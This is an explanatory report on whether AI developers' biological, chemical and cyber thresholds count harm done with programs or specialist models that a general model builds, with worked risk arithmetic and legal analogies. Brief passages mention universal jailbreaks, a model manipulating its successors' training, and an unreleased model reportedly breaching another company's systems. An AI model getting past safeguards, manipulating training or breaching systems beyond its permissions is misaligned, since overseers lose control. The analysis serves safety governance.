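# Whether developers' biological, chemical and cyber thresholds count harm done with tools an AI model builds

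## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and tools built by models

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and sets out what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each publish one. Their models are general-purpose, so a single one can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks in almost any field. Among other risks, the frameworks cover people using such a model to make a biological or chemical weapon or to break into computer systems. But a general model can also write a program, or train a smaller and more specialised model, that someone later uses for the same purpose without the general model. Whether a framework counts harm of that kind depends on its exact wording.

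### How a framework works

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic released the first version of its policy that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, four more joined them later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. The companies began doing this voluntarily, and Anthropic still describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework", although a California law now requires large developers to publish something similar.

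OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A tool that helps one thief steal from a few bank accounts meets neither definition, whether a person or an AI model built it.

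Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Two developers, Magic and xAI, rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, according to METR. Most companies instead describe their thresholds in a sentence or two about what a model could do or could help some kind of person do, so someone has to judge whether a particular model fits the description.

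Developers start by testing the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. Testers also try to draw out everything a model can do, a practice called elicitation. They may give it extra software, or use a version that does not refuse, because a model that refuses looks less capable than it is.

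Developers decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evaluation results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve a periodic Risk Report, in which the company states whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. The officer's listed duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". When a threshold is ambiguous, therefore, the developer's interpretation takes effect first.

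The last part of a framework is its safeguards. These include training a model to refuse, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), vetted access for trusted users, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief could copy to run the model. OpenAI has two threshold levels. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. According to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached a relevant threshold. A safety case is a detailed argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Anthropic has stopped prescribing fixed lists of controls for future models and asks for a strong argument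 instead. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its model Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures the company took before it was certain: its strictest security rules for all work involving Astra, monitoring whenever the model ran with tools, and a pause for the many workloads that did not yet meet the new standard. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reports that Astra met the Critical threshold in further tests, the first OpenAI model to do so.

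### Uplift and baseline

Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a source of help raises someone's chance of success above a baseline. Suppose a man who has never done any carpentry wants to build a safe staircase by summer. With library books and a hardware shop, his chance of success is 10%. If he can also ring a carpenter friend whenever he gets stuck, it is 60%. The books and shop are the baseline, and the friend's uplift is 50 percentage points. If online videos had already raised the baseline to 40%, the same friend, with the same knowledge, would add only 20 points.

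Uplift is how much more able someone is to cause harm with an AI model than without it. A developer can measure it by giving one group of volunteers the model, keeping it from another group, and setting both the same task. The three developers define "without it" differently. OpenAI compares with the tools available in 2021. For one of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, in the passage that METR quotes, uses a world without generative AI as the baseline.

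A baseline's date affects whether it includes tools that models have built. Suppose a model wrote a useful program in 2025 and somebody posted it online. If the baseline is the world of 2026, attackers could have found the program anyway, so a new model is not blamed for it. A baseline fixed at 2021 or 2023 excludes the program, but that leaves open whether the program's effects count as the work of any model.

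### The three frameworks and their versions

Developers revise these texts often, and small changes of wording can matter. Anthropic lists five versions between February and July 2026, one of which rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026, the company also clarified an ambiguous threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress, explaining that it referred to progress in what AI systems can do rather than to researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026).

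OpenAI's framework is much older, with version 2 dating from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), of 18 November, describes safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. No numbered successor to version 2 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so version 2 is the text to read.

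Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, which Flynn and colleagues describe as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Its older thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, concern severe harm. The table uses the list of Google DeepMind's areas that METR drew up for version 3.0.

| Framework | Version and date | Areas covered |
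|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and development; misalignment |

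Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, although METR listed cyber operations among the areas of the older version 2.2. The question of whether a cyber threshold counts a program that finds security flaws therefore does not apply to the current policy.

### What counts as a model-built tool

A model-built tool is software, or a trained specialist model, that a general model makes wholly or largely and that can then run without the general model. The term is easy to apply too broadly, so a harmless example helps clarify it. A chemist at a detergent company asks a general model for an enzyme that removes stains in cold water.

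The general model calls a structure-prediction program that university researchers wrote years ago to judge how a candidate enzyme would fold. The program is a tool that the model uses but did not build. The model only chooses to run it and interprets the output. The scaffold is the surrounding software that passes the model's commands to the program, stores the model's notes and lets the model try again after a failure. It does nothing without the model.

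The chemist receives a report with twenty candidate sequences. The report is an artefact, which she can copy and share, but it contains answers only to the question she asked. If the general model writes her a program that proposes enzymes for any washing temperature and type of stain, that program is a model-built tool. After cancelling her subscription, she can still use it to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the model wrote it.

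Whether something counts as a tool built by a model therefore depends on who made it and whether it can still handle new cases without the general model. An exploit, a piece of code that uses a flaw in a program to gain access or control, is a borderline case. It works without the model on every machine that still has the flaw, but it does only one job and becomes less useful as people patch their machines. That makes it closer to an artefact, whereas a program that searches for new flaws and writes exploits for them is clearly a tool. A scaffold can also be a tool. If Claude writes software that steers a freely downloadable model through a task, Claude has built a tool, because the software runs without Claude.

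"In large part" has no exact measure either. A working program that a model wrote from a two-sentence request is a model-built tool, while a ten-thousand-line program that includes one function from a chatbot is not. Many real projects will fall between these cases, with a person and a model exchanging drafts for weeks.

Reusable tools come in three kinds. The simplest is ordinary software, which consists of written instructions and contains nothing learned from data, such as a scanner that flags a known type of error in source code. Writing it may take little more than the general model's time. It can often run on a laptop, and a competent reader can check it line by line.

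An assembled pipeline joins existing programs so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. The chemist's enzyme program might chain a public database of sequences, a filter that discards unstable candidates, and a published biological design tool. Biological design tools are software, usually trained on biological data, that predicts or designs molecules or sequences. The general model chooses the parts and settings and writes the connecting code. This helps an expert who could have joined the parts in a day only a little, but it may help someone who did not know the parts existed a great deal.

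A general model can also produce a specialist model, either by training one from scratch or by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on narrower data. The general model collects the examples, writes the training code, starts the runs and checks the results, producing a new file of weights. Data and computing power limit this work far more than they limit writing a scanner. The specialist can be better at its one task than the general model that made it, just as a chess engine can beat its programmers. A test that only puts questions to the general model could therefore miss an ability that the model can build into a specialist.

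### Why the question arises

Anyone who has a finished tool can easily copy it and give it to people who have never used the general model, and they can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. In an ordinary conversation with Claude or ChatGPT, by contrast, each request goes through the company's servers and whatever screening the company has put there.

One could reply that the developer can see the tool being built. A general model can refuse to write software for a weapon, and monitoring can catch the request. This reply seems right for a tool with one obvious harmful purpose, but it is weaker for the large amount of software in biology and computer security that has both good and bad uses. A scanner that finds flaws for a defender will find the same flaws for an intruder, and the request to build it may look the same in both cases.

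At least one safety framework addresses specialist tools. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, says in a passage of its framework that METR quotes that it intends to develop measures for biological design tools. The passage doesn't specify who or what makes the tools, which is an awkward omission in a framework about general models.

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing those who can use it with those who cannot. But a tool the model builds can spread to people who have never used the model. In a trial, these people would belong to the group without access, and their success with the tool would make the model look less useful than it is. Whether a threshold takes them into account depends on whether it counts only harm from what the general model itself answers or does (the narrow reading) or also harm done with tools that the model built (the broad reading).

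## The two readings and how to tell them apart

The narrow reading counts only harm from what the general model itself answers or does, while the broad reading also counts harm that people do with the tools it built. The boundary needs some care because writing a tool is itself something a model does. In the example of the chemist who wanted a cold-water enzyme, the twenty sequences in her report are the general model's own answer, even though it ran other people's software to find them. If she asks the finished program about a new stain a month later, the sequences it proposes are the tool's output, because the general model never worked on that stain. Both readings would count harm done with the report, but only the broad one would count harm done with the later sequences.

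### Splitting the expected harm

Thresholds rarely include a number, but a number makes the disagreement easier to see. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate the risk of an attack from four factors: how many people attempt it, how often each tries per year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation for each route to harm, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and add up the routes to get the added expected harm. "Expected" means that each possible harm counts in proportion to its chance, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 10 deaths.

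That sum splits into two parts:

*total added expected harm = direct part + tool part*

The direct part is the harm that follows from the general model's own answers and actions. The tool part is any further harm from the tools it builds, so an attack that would have succeeded with the model's direct help alone counts only toward the direct part. A model reaches the threshold on the narrow reading if the direct part alone reaches it, and on the broad reading if the two parts together do. The readings therefore give different results only when the direct part is below the threshold and the sum is not.

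Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 100 expected deaths a year. The general model's direct help adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people, which comes to 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 expected deaths. There is also a 10% chance that someone uses the model to build a tool that adds 8 points to the yearly chance of such an event, which comes to 0.10 × 0.08 × 10,000 = 80 expected deaths. The total is 50 on the narrow reading, which counts only the direct help, and 130 on the broad reading, which also counts the tool. The model therefore exceeds the threshold only on the broad reading.

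The 80 is an average of two different situations. Nine times out of ten, nobody builds the tool and the added harm stays at 50, but one time in ten somebody does, and the total is 850. A developer who learns that somebody has built the tool should stop using the average.

The tool part also depends on how many people receive copies. Suppose the 8 points assume that 1,000 people have a copy, that one in a thousand of them attempts an attack in a given year, and that the tool raises that person's chance of success by 8 points. If nothing else changes, the tool part is proportional to the number of copies.

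| People with a copy | Tool part | Narrow total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 625 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| 5,000 | 400 | 50 | 450 |

With 250 copies, both readings put the model below the threshold. With 625 or more, they give different results, although the general model is the same in every row. The straight line is a simplification, because everyone with a copy has the same tool, so one software patch might stop them all, and because later copies may go to people with less interest in attacking anybody.

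*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "efficacy uplift", a better chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. It also measures "target uplift", the ability to go after larger and better defended victims. Copying a tool mainly increases volume. An uplift trial compares success rates, so it measures efficacy and would give the same result for 250 copies of a tool as for 5,000.

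Restricting access to the general model reduces the direct part of the harm, but not the part done with tools people already have. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public reaches through the developer's servers. Vetted access lowers the factor. Publishing the weights can raise it above 1, because people can then copy the model and remove its safety training. A finished tool on somebody's laptop is closer to published weights, even if the model that built it never left the developer's servers. Suppose vetting cuts the direct part of the example from 50 to 5. If 1,000 people already have the tool, the tool part remains 800, though vetting makes it harder to build another tool.

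### Five questions to ask of a clause

Five questions help to show which reading the wording of a threshold supports:

1. Who or what is the subject of the sentence?
2. Does the verb name help, an outcome or an act?
3. Whose abilities count?
4. What is the baseline?
5. Does the text on testing or safeguards narrow what the threshold says?

The two readings can be tried on a typical biological threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reported in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that the biological thresholds in most frameworks were slight variations on one idea: whether an AI model or system could significantly enable people with little scientific training to acquire, make or use a biological weapon, beyond what they could manage with other resources.

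The subject there is "an AI model or system". A scaffold plausibly belongs to the system. A program running on a stranger's laptop without the general model does not, although the model may still have enabled what the stranger does with the program. Some thresholds have no such subject. In its report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum quotes one from Meta that begins "Automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment". This describes an event that a program written by a model could cause, just as the model itself could.

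Verbs of help, such as "enable", favour the broad reading, because giving someone a working tool is an ordinary way of enabling them. Verbs of action, such as "discover" or "execute", favour the narrow one, though not decisively, since some people will say that a model discovered a flaw if it wrote the scanner that found it. Words for an outcome, such as deaths or economic damage, do not specify how the harm must come about.

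A threshold's verb is a safer guide than the label people attach to it. The Forum's cyber report lists Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as a capability threshold, while Anterola and colleagues call the same wording outcome-oriented. They also point out that a model could reach a threshold worded as an ability without reaching one worded as an amount of harm.

It matters whom a threshold names, because the person who builds a tool and the person who uses it may have very different skills. An expert might spend a month using a general model to build a program, then give it to twenty novices who could never have specified it. A threshold about what novices can do with the model's help covers this case if receiving the program counts as help, but not if only people who use the model themselves count. A trial in which novices use the model would miss the case under either reading, since those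 novices would not have built the program. The Forum's cyber report leaves open the related question of whether uplift should mean a small gain spread across many novices or a large gain for one attacker.

A baseline can also stop a tool from counting once the tool is public. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, concerns uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Once someone posts the tool online, the 800 in the example above becomes part of the baseline, and the next model's total falls back to 50, even on the broad reading. Murray and colleagues instead compare against attackers who make little or no use of AI, which keeps such a tool out of the baseline. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question for the industry.

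The last question is whether the threat scenarios in the rest of the document include an attacker who never uses the general model directly. Developers decide what to test through threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model, by what steps, and with what result. The Forum's cyber report suggests matching each threat scenario to a test. If every scenario has the attacker prompting the general model, no test will cover an attacker who uses only a tool the model built, even if the threshold is worded broadly enough to include that harm.

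A developer's tests don't seem to settle what the sentence means unless the framework says that they define the threshold. Tests are samples of evidence, and Murray and colleagues describe benchmark scores as imperfect proxies even for a model's abilities. The safeguards are even weaker evidence of what the sentence means. Refusals and monitoring act on the general model, which might suggest that its developer had only direct misuse in mind, but a refusal can also stop someone from building a tool.

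### The case for the broad reading

When a threshold describes an outcome, the argument for the broad reading rests mostly on the threshold's wording. A clause about added expected harm does not exclude harm done with a program. Ten thousand deaths are the same outcome whether the attacker followed a model's instructions or ran software that the model wrote. A defender of the narrow reading can answer that the harm must still be attributable to the model in some sense. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that outcome-based assessments test whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model would not meet that test by writing a tool that any competent programmer could have written quickly.

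The purpose of the thresholds is also an argument for counting harm done with tools a model builds. Developers publish thresholds so that safeguards are in place before severe harm happens, and a reading that leaves out a large share of the harm works against that. Courts often reason from purpose too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes legal concepts as functional, since the values they serve help shape their meaning.

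A British pollution case from 1998 shows how much this can change the answer. A company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. It had bypassed the tank's spill barrier with an extension pipe, according to InforMEA's *Environment Agency v. Empress Car Co. (Albertillery) Ltd* (1998). A stranger opened the tap, and the judges held that the company had caused the pollution. The case digest *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* quotes their reasoning that whether someone caused something depends on the rule being used to assign responsibility. The rule here was meant to keep rivers clean, and strangers opening taps are an ordinary hazard of storing diesel beside a river.

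An argument from purpose alone would count too much, however, because every safety rule is meant to prevent harm and a general model contributes to a great many things. If a model helps write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, attackers will eventually use that compiler too. The broad reading therefore needs some way to limit how much such remote contributions count.

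One way to tell the two readings apart comes from *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), a UK Supreme Court case about an oil well. The council had approved the well after assessing only the greenhouse gases released at the site, not those from burning the oil elsewhere. The judges held by three to two that burning the oil was an effect of extracting it. Everyone in the case agreed that the oil would inevitably end up as fuel. Refining it did not change its basic nature, and the council could readily estimate the emissions. The majority contrasted oil with steel, which has so many possible uses that nobody may be able to make a meaningful estimate of the resulting emissions.

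Some model-built tools resemble the oil because their use is predictable, such as a program that only breaks into one type of industrial controller. A general program for designing proteins is closer to steel. Burning the oil was certain and misuse of a tool is not, so the comparison supports the broad reading only up to a point. But thresholds deal with risk, and expected harm already accounts for uncertainty by multiplying each harm by its chance. The same calculation excludes the compiler, because attackers already have plenty of compilers and one more adds almost nothing to their chance of success.

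### The case for the narrow reading

The broad reading would count harm even when a model writes a program, the person who asked for it passes it on, and a recipient misuses it months later. In the United States, a case about a railway that would carry oil was decided the opposite way from the Surrey well case. According to *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a project's environmental effects need not study upstream or downstream projects that are separate in time or place, or outside its control. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that even a foreseeable project can break the chain of causation, and that agencies often have "no regulatory authority over those separate projects". AI developers could similarly argue that they have no authority over a program on someone else's computer.

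The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* objects to the ruling on the grounds that the Court accepts the same causal chains when it decides who may sue. An AI developer also has more control than the railway's regulator had, because its own model writes the program. The developer can refuse requests for such programs or delay the release of a model that builds them too well.

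More importantly, the length of the chain already lowers the tool part, because Anterola and colleagues calculate a multi-step attack's chance of success by multiplying the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If the example included a middleman who passes the tool on only half the time, the tool part would drop from 80 to 40 and the broad total would be 90, so the model would be below the threshold on both readings. Excluding the whole chain because it is long would discount it a second time. The objection is still right that each added step requires another guess. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market.

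The harm also depends on a person freely choosing to use the tool. Anglo-American law often treats such a choice as breaking the chain of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions: the later person acts voluntarily and with serious fault, is a responsible adult, and has a motive that the earlier person did not supply. Someone who downloads a program and attacks a hospital with it meets all of them.

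In *R v Kennedy* (2007), British judges applied the same principle to a man who had supplied heroin to an adult, who then injected it and died. They held that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter. Casemine's *Establishing Personal Autonomy in Unlawful Act Manslaughter* notes that the judges also criticised a lower court for misapplying the diesel tank ruling, since causation depends on the legal context. The two decisions are compatible because the earlier one concerned a river pollution rule, while *Kennedy* concerned homicide.

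This argument doesn't separate the two readings, though, because someone who asks a chatbot for instructions and then follows them has also made a free choice. If harm that depended on a free choice didn't count, misuse thresholds would exclude nearly all harm from a model's direct help as well as harm from the tools it builds, and would count almost nothing. Legal causation mostly concerns whom to punish or make pay after harm has happened. Developers use thresholds to decide when to add protection beforehand, so predictable crimes matter as much as predictable accidents.

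The worry about double counting has more substance, because many tools have other makers too. If a general model fine-tunes a protein model that a university published, the university may have its own safety review, and both the university and the developer could count the same 80 expected deaths. This matters little for deciding when to add safeguards, since both can take precautions against the same harm. The law often holds each of several people who contributed to a harm fully liable for it. Double counting would matter if a regulator added up every developer's figures to estimate the total danger to the country.

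Subtracting the baseline also removes much of the overlap. In the example, nobody would have built the tool without the general model. If there was already a 9% chance that someone would build it using the university's software and ordinary programming, then the model raised the chance by only one percentage point, to 10%. The tool part is now 0.01 × 0.08 × 10,000 = 8, and the broad total is 58. A developer who applies the broad reading honestly will often find that the model contributed little to a dangerous tool.

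The best argument for the narrow reading is probably that harm done with tools is hard to measure. The Forum's cyber report notes that thresholds stated as amounts of risk measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably, while thresholds stated as capabilities are easier to test. Even the risk from direct use of the model is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues had to supply their own illustrative attack volumes and success rates for their cyber model, and they concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support any numerical limit. Counting harm done with tools also requires estimates of the chance that somebody builds the tool, the number of copies and the intentions of the people who have them. A developer could choose estimates that put its model on whichever side of the threshold it preferred.

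However, leaving out the tool part amounts to estimating it at zero, which is right only if model-built tools never add harm. Developers can also measure some of the missing quantities. A developer can ask its model to build a tool, switch the model off, and test what people can do with the tool. The number of copies would still be a guess, but Murray and colleagues already handle such quantities by asking experts for a best estimate and a range. They also argue that laying out the steps is useful before anyone attaches numbers to them. A developer could at least record the tool route and say what would make it serious.

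Companies also made the promises in these documents largely voluntarily, so one could argue that they owe the public only what they wrote. Lord Sales dissented on similar grounds in the Surrey case. He reasoned that even indirect effects had to be effects "of the project", and that on a natural reading the burning of the oil was not. If outsiders keep finding wider duties in voluntary texts, companies may write vaguer ones next time. They also have a legal reason to be careful, since California's law, according to Anterola and colleagues, penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework.

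When a contract is ambiguous, courts sometimes decide against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. The same reasoning seems fair for a safety framework, especially since the public had no part in drafting it and the developer gets the first say on what it means. A developer that intends the narrow reading can say so in one sentence. Anthropic made a similar clarification in April 2026, when it explained what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress.

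## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It still seems to be the latest version, since Zinner (2026) linked to it as the company's policy in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* on 12 November. Its thresholds are in a three-column table. The left column describes what an AI system can do, the middle column lists what Anthropic plans to do about it, and the right column gives the safety argument that Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to make.

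Two of the table's four rows concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models, call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. The five questions give these answers:

| Question | CB-1, non-novel weapons | CB-2, novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI systems | AI systems, then a team "using the model" |
| Verb | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
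| Whose abilities | People with a basic technical background | A well-funded team that includes recent PhD graduates |
| Baseline | None given | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Text on tests and safeguards | Names no tests; the safety argument covers users of the model and thieves of its weights | The same, to a higher standard |

### CB-1 and the word "help"

A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

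"Significantly help" describes what the person gains and doesn't specify how the help is given. A model that writes a working program for a novice has helped the novice, just as an accountant who builds a spreadsheet for a shopkeeper has helped with her taxes, even if he is away when she uses it. Nothing in the left column limits help to conversation. That limit would need extra words, such as "by answering questions".

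If the shopkeeper passes the spreadsheet to a neighbour, it is less clear whether the accountant has helped the neighbour too. It seems natural to say yes, because the spreadsheet does the same work for both, but someone could reasonably answer that only the shopkeeper helped. It is similarly unclear under CB-1 whether Claude has helped novices when an expert uses Claude to build a program and then gives them the program.

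The threshold's subject, "AI systems", doesn't settle whether harm done with tools Claude builds counts. If Claude trains a specialist biology model for a customer, that model is itself an AI system and might help novices a great deal. But Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the risks of "Anthropic's models and actions", and a model on a customer's computer isn't Anthropic's. A program that contains nothing learned from data isn't an AI system. Harm done with either kind of tool therefore has to count through what Claude did to build it.

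There is some evidence that Anthropic had direct users in mind. In May 2025, when explaining a change to its security standard, Anthropic described the danger behind the predecessor of CB-1 as "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards on almost any request. Someone who has only a tool the model built has no access to the model itself. However, Anthropic made the remark to explain why it had left certain insiders out of the standard, not to define what counts as help, so it is weak evidence about the threshold.

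CB-1 also lacks a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. If the baseline is whatever is already on the internet, a tool stops counting once someone posts it. Anthropic limits this problem by promising that its Risk Reports will assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, not only how much its models add to the risk from other developers' models.

### CB-2 and the specialist it replaces

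CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team with such a model could do everything from designing an agent to deploying it without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

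Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) used "significantly help" for novel weapons as well, and the company replaced that phrase with the current verb in version 3.3, in May 2026. Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". The change matters for tools because a program can help a team a great deal without replacing anyone on it. In June, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Going by the verb alone, it seems Mythos 5 would have met the old threshold but not the new one.

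The new wording still covers a wide range of methods, because anything that makes a specialist unnecessary functionally replaces her. But it doesn't cover a program that helps a team with its own specialist work ten times faster, since the team still needs her.

The broad reading of Anthropic's sentence fits better in a case where a team spends a month with Claude building a design program, cancels its subscription, and runs the program for a year. In the tenth month, a bystander would probably say the team was using the program, not Claude. But the sentence is about what the team could accomplish over the whole project, and the project did use Claude.

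A second team that only receives a copy of the program has never used the model, so the phrase "using the model" seems to exclude it. This exclusion has a limited effect because CB-2 describes a hypothetical team. If a team with money and recent PhD graduates could complete the work with the program, a similar team could usually have asked Claude to build the program first, and the model would reach the threshold because of that team. The exception is a program that such a team couldn't have built even with Claude's help, perhaps because professional engineers spent a year on it. The exclusion matters more for CB-1, since a novice often wouldn't know what program to ask for.

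Whether the expertise includes building tools depends on what the specialist would have done. Anthropic lists agent design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination, "as relevant", and doesn't mention software. But a specialist recruited for design work may well bring her own programs or write new ones, and a model that writes them is doing part of her job. The word "functionally" also supports counting tool-building, because it makes the test whether the job gets done, and a model can build a program that solves a problem the model couldn't solve by itself.

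A single tool also matters more under CB-2 than under a threshold stated as an amount of harm, where harm done with tools adds to the harm from direct help. CB-2 requires a model to cover the whole process, so one missing step keeps it below the threshold. For example, a team might need a specialist's help at four stages, of which Claude can handle three directly and build a program for the fourth. Claude then reaches the threshold on the broad reading but not on the narrow one, under which the team still has to recruit the specialist. If Claude could handle only two stages directly, it would stay below the threshold on both readings, even with the program.

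Anthropic's summaries of CB-2 don't settle whether the threshold counts harm done with tools a model builds. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the threshold as "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which again doesn't specify the method. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, describes the assessment as a question of whether models can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. Acceleration would include a model writing a program that speeds up a team's own specialist, so the tests may cover more than the threshold requires.

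### What the 2023 baseline does

The 2023 baseline comes from a footnote to the word "otherwise" in the sentence about recruiting a specialist. The baseline therefore excludes a specialist model that Claude trained after 2023, even if somebody has published it. It is less clear whether the baseline excludes an ordinary program, because the footnote restricts only AI models. The sensible answer is that it does if only a later model made the program possible, because the program would not have existed in 2023.

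The same date can also lead to overcounting. A world with only the AI models of 2023 lacks the biological design tools that universities trained in 2024 and 2025. A team that combines Claude with one of these tools will do better than the baseline, although much of the gain may come from the university's work. Anthropic doesn't explain how to separate Claude's contribution from the tool's. It introduces the year with "e.g.", so its staff can choose another comparison.

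The baseline is also hard to reconcile with the word "currently" in the sentence before it. If downloadable tools made the specialists unnecessary, scarce expertise would no longer be the main barrier, and a literal reader could conclude that no model can reach CB-2 any more. Reading both sentences as referring to conditions in 2023 avoids that result.

### Users, thieves and people with a finished tool

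The right column is much more specific about how harm occurs. For CB-1, a developer should argue that its model does little to raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the apps and programming interfaces customers use to reach a model. The same phrase appears in the CB-2 row, where it applies to threat actors in general.

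Someone who receives a finished program that a friend built with Claude has used no product surface and stolen no weights. The friend's use of Claude is not the usage Anthropic describes, because Anthropic wrote "their usage", and "their" refers to the people who become more likely to cause the harm. A developer could therefore make the recommended argument in full without considering anyone who received a tool from somebody else.

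A broad reading of the thresholds in the left column seems stronger than one limited to users and thieves. Anthropic evidently knew how to limit a clause to those people, since it did so in the right column, but it put no such limit in the thresholds. The columns also serve different purposes, since the left one determines when a model needs more protection and the right one describes what that protection should achieve. The limit in the right column could still support a narrow reading of the left if Anthropic pictured the same people in both.

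Elsewhere in the table, Anthropic counts harm that passes through something a model helped to make. The row on misaligned AI covers a model that manipulates its successors' training and so raises the odds of a catastrophe much later. Anthropic spelled out the indirect route there but not for weapons, which could support the narrow reading. Still, the row shows that delay and an intermediate system don't by themselves put harm outside the policy.

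The full document, including both appendices and the changelog, does not mention specialist models or programs that a general model builds for a user. The closest passage is a note on the October 2024 version about distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic had removed protection against distillation attacks from its lower security standard, while noting that distillation "remains a concern for more capable models". The company had therefore at least considered that someone could use Claude's outputs to copy its abilities into a model that runs without Claude.

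Anthropic's safeguards can stop a model from building tools even where the recommended argument ignores the people who later receive those tools. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because capable attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A block that wide would presumably stop many requests for biology software too. For CB-2, Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers. The policy already allows it to include routes that rely on AI-built tools.

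### Cyber, nuclear and radiological weapons

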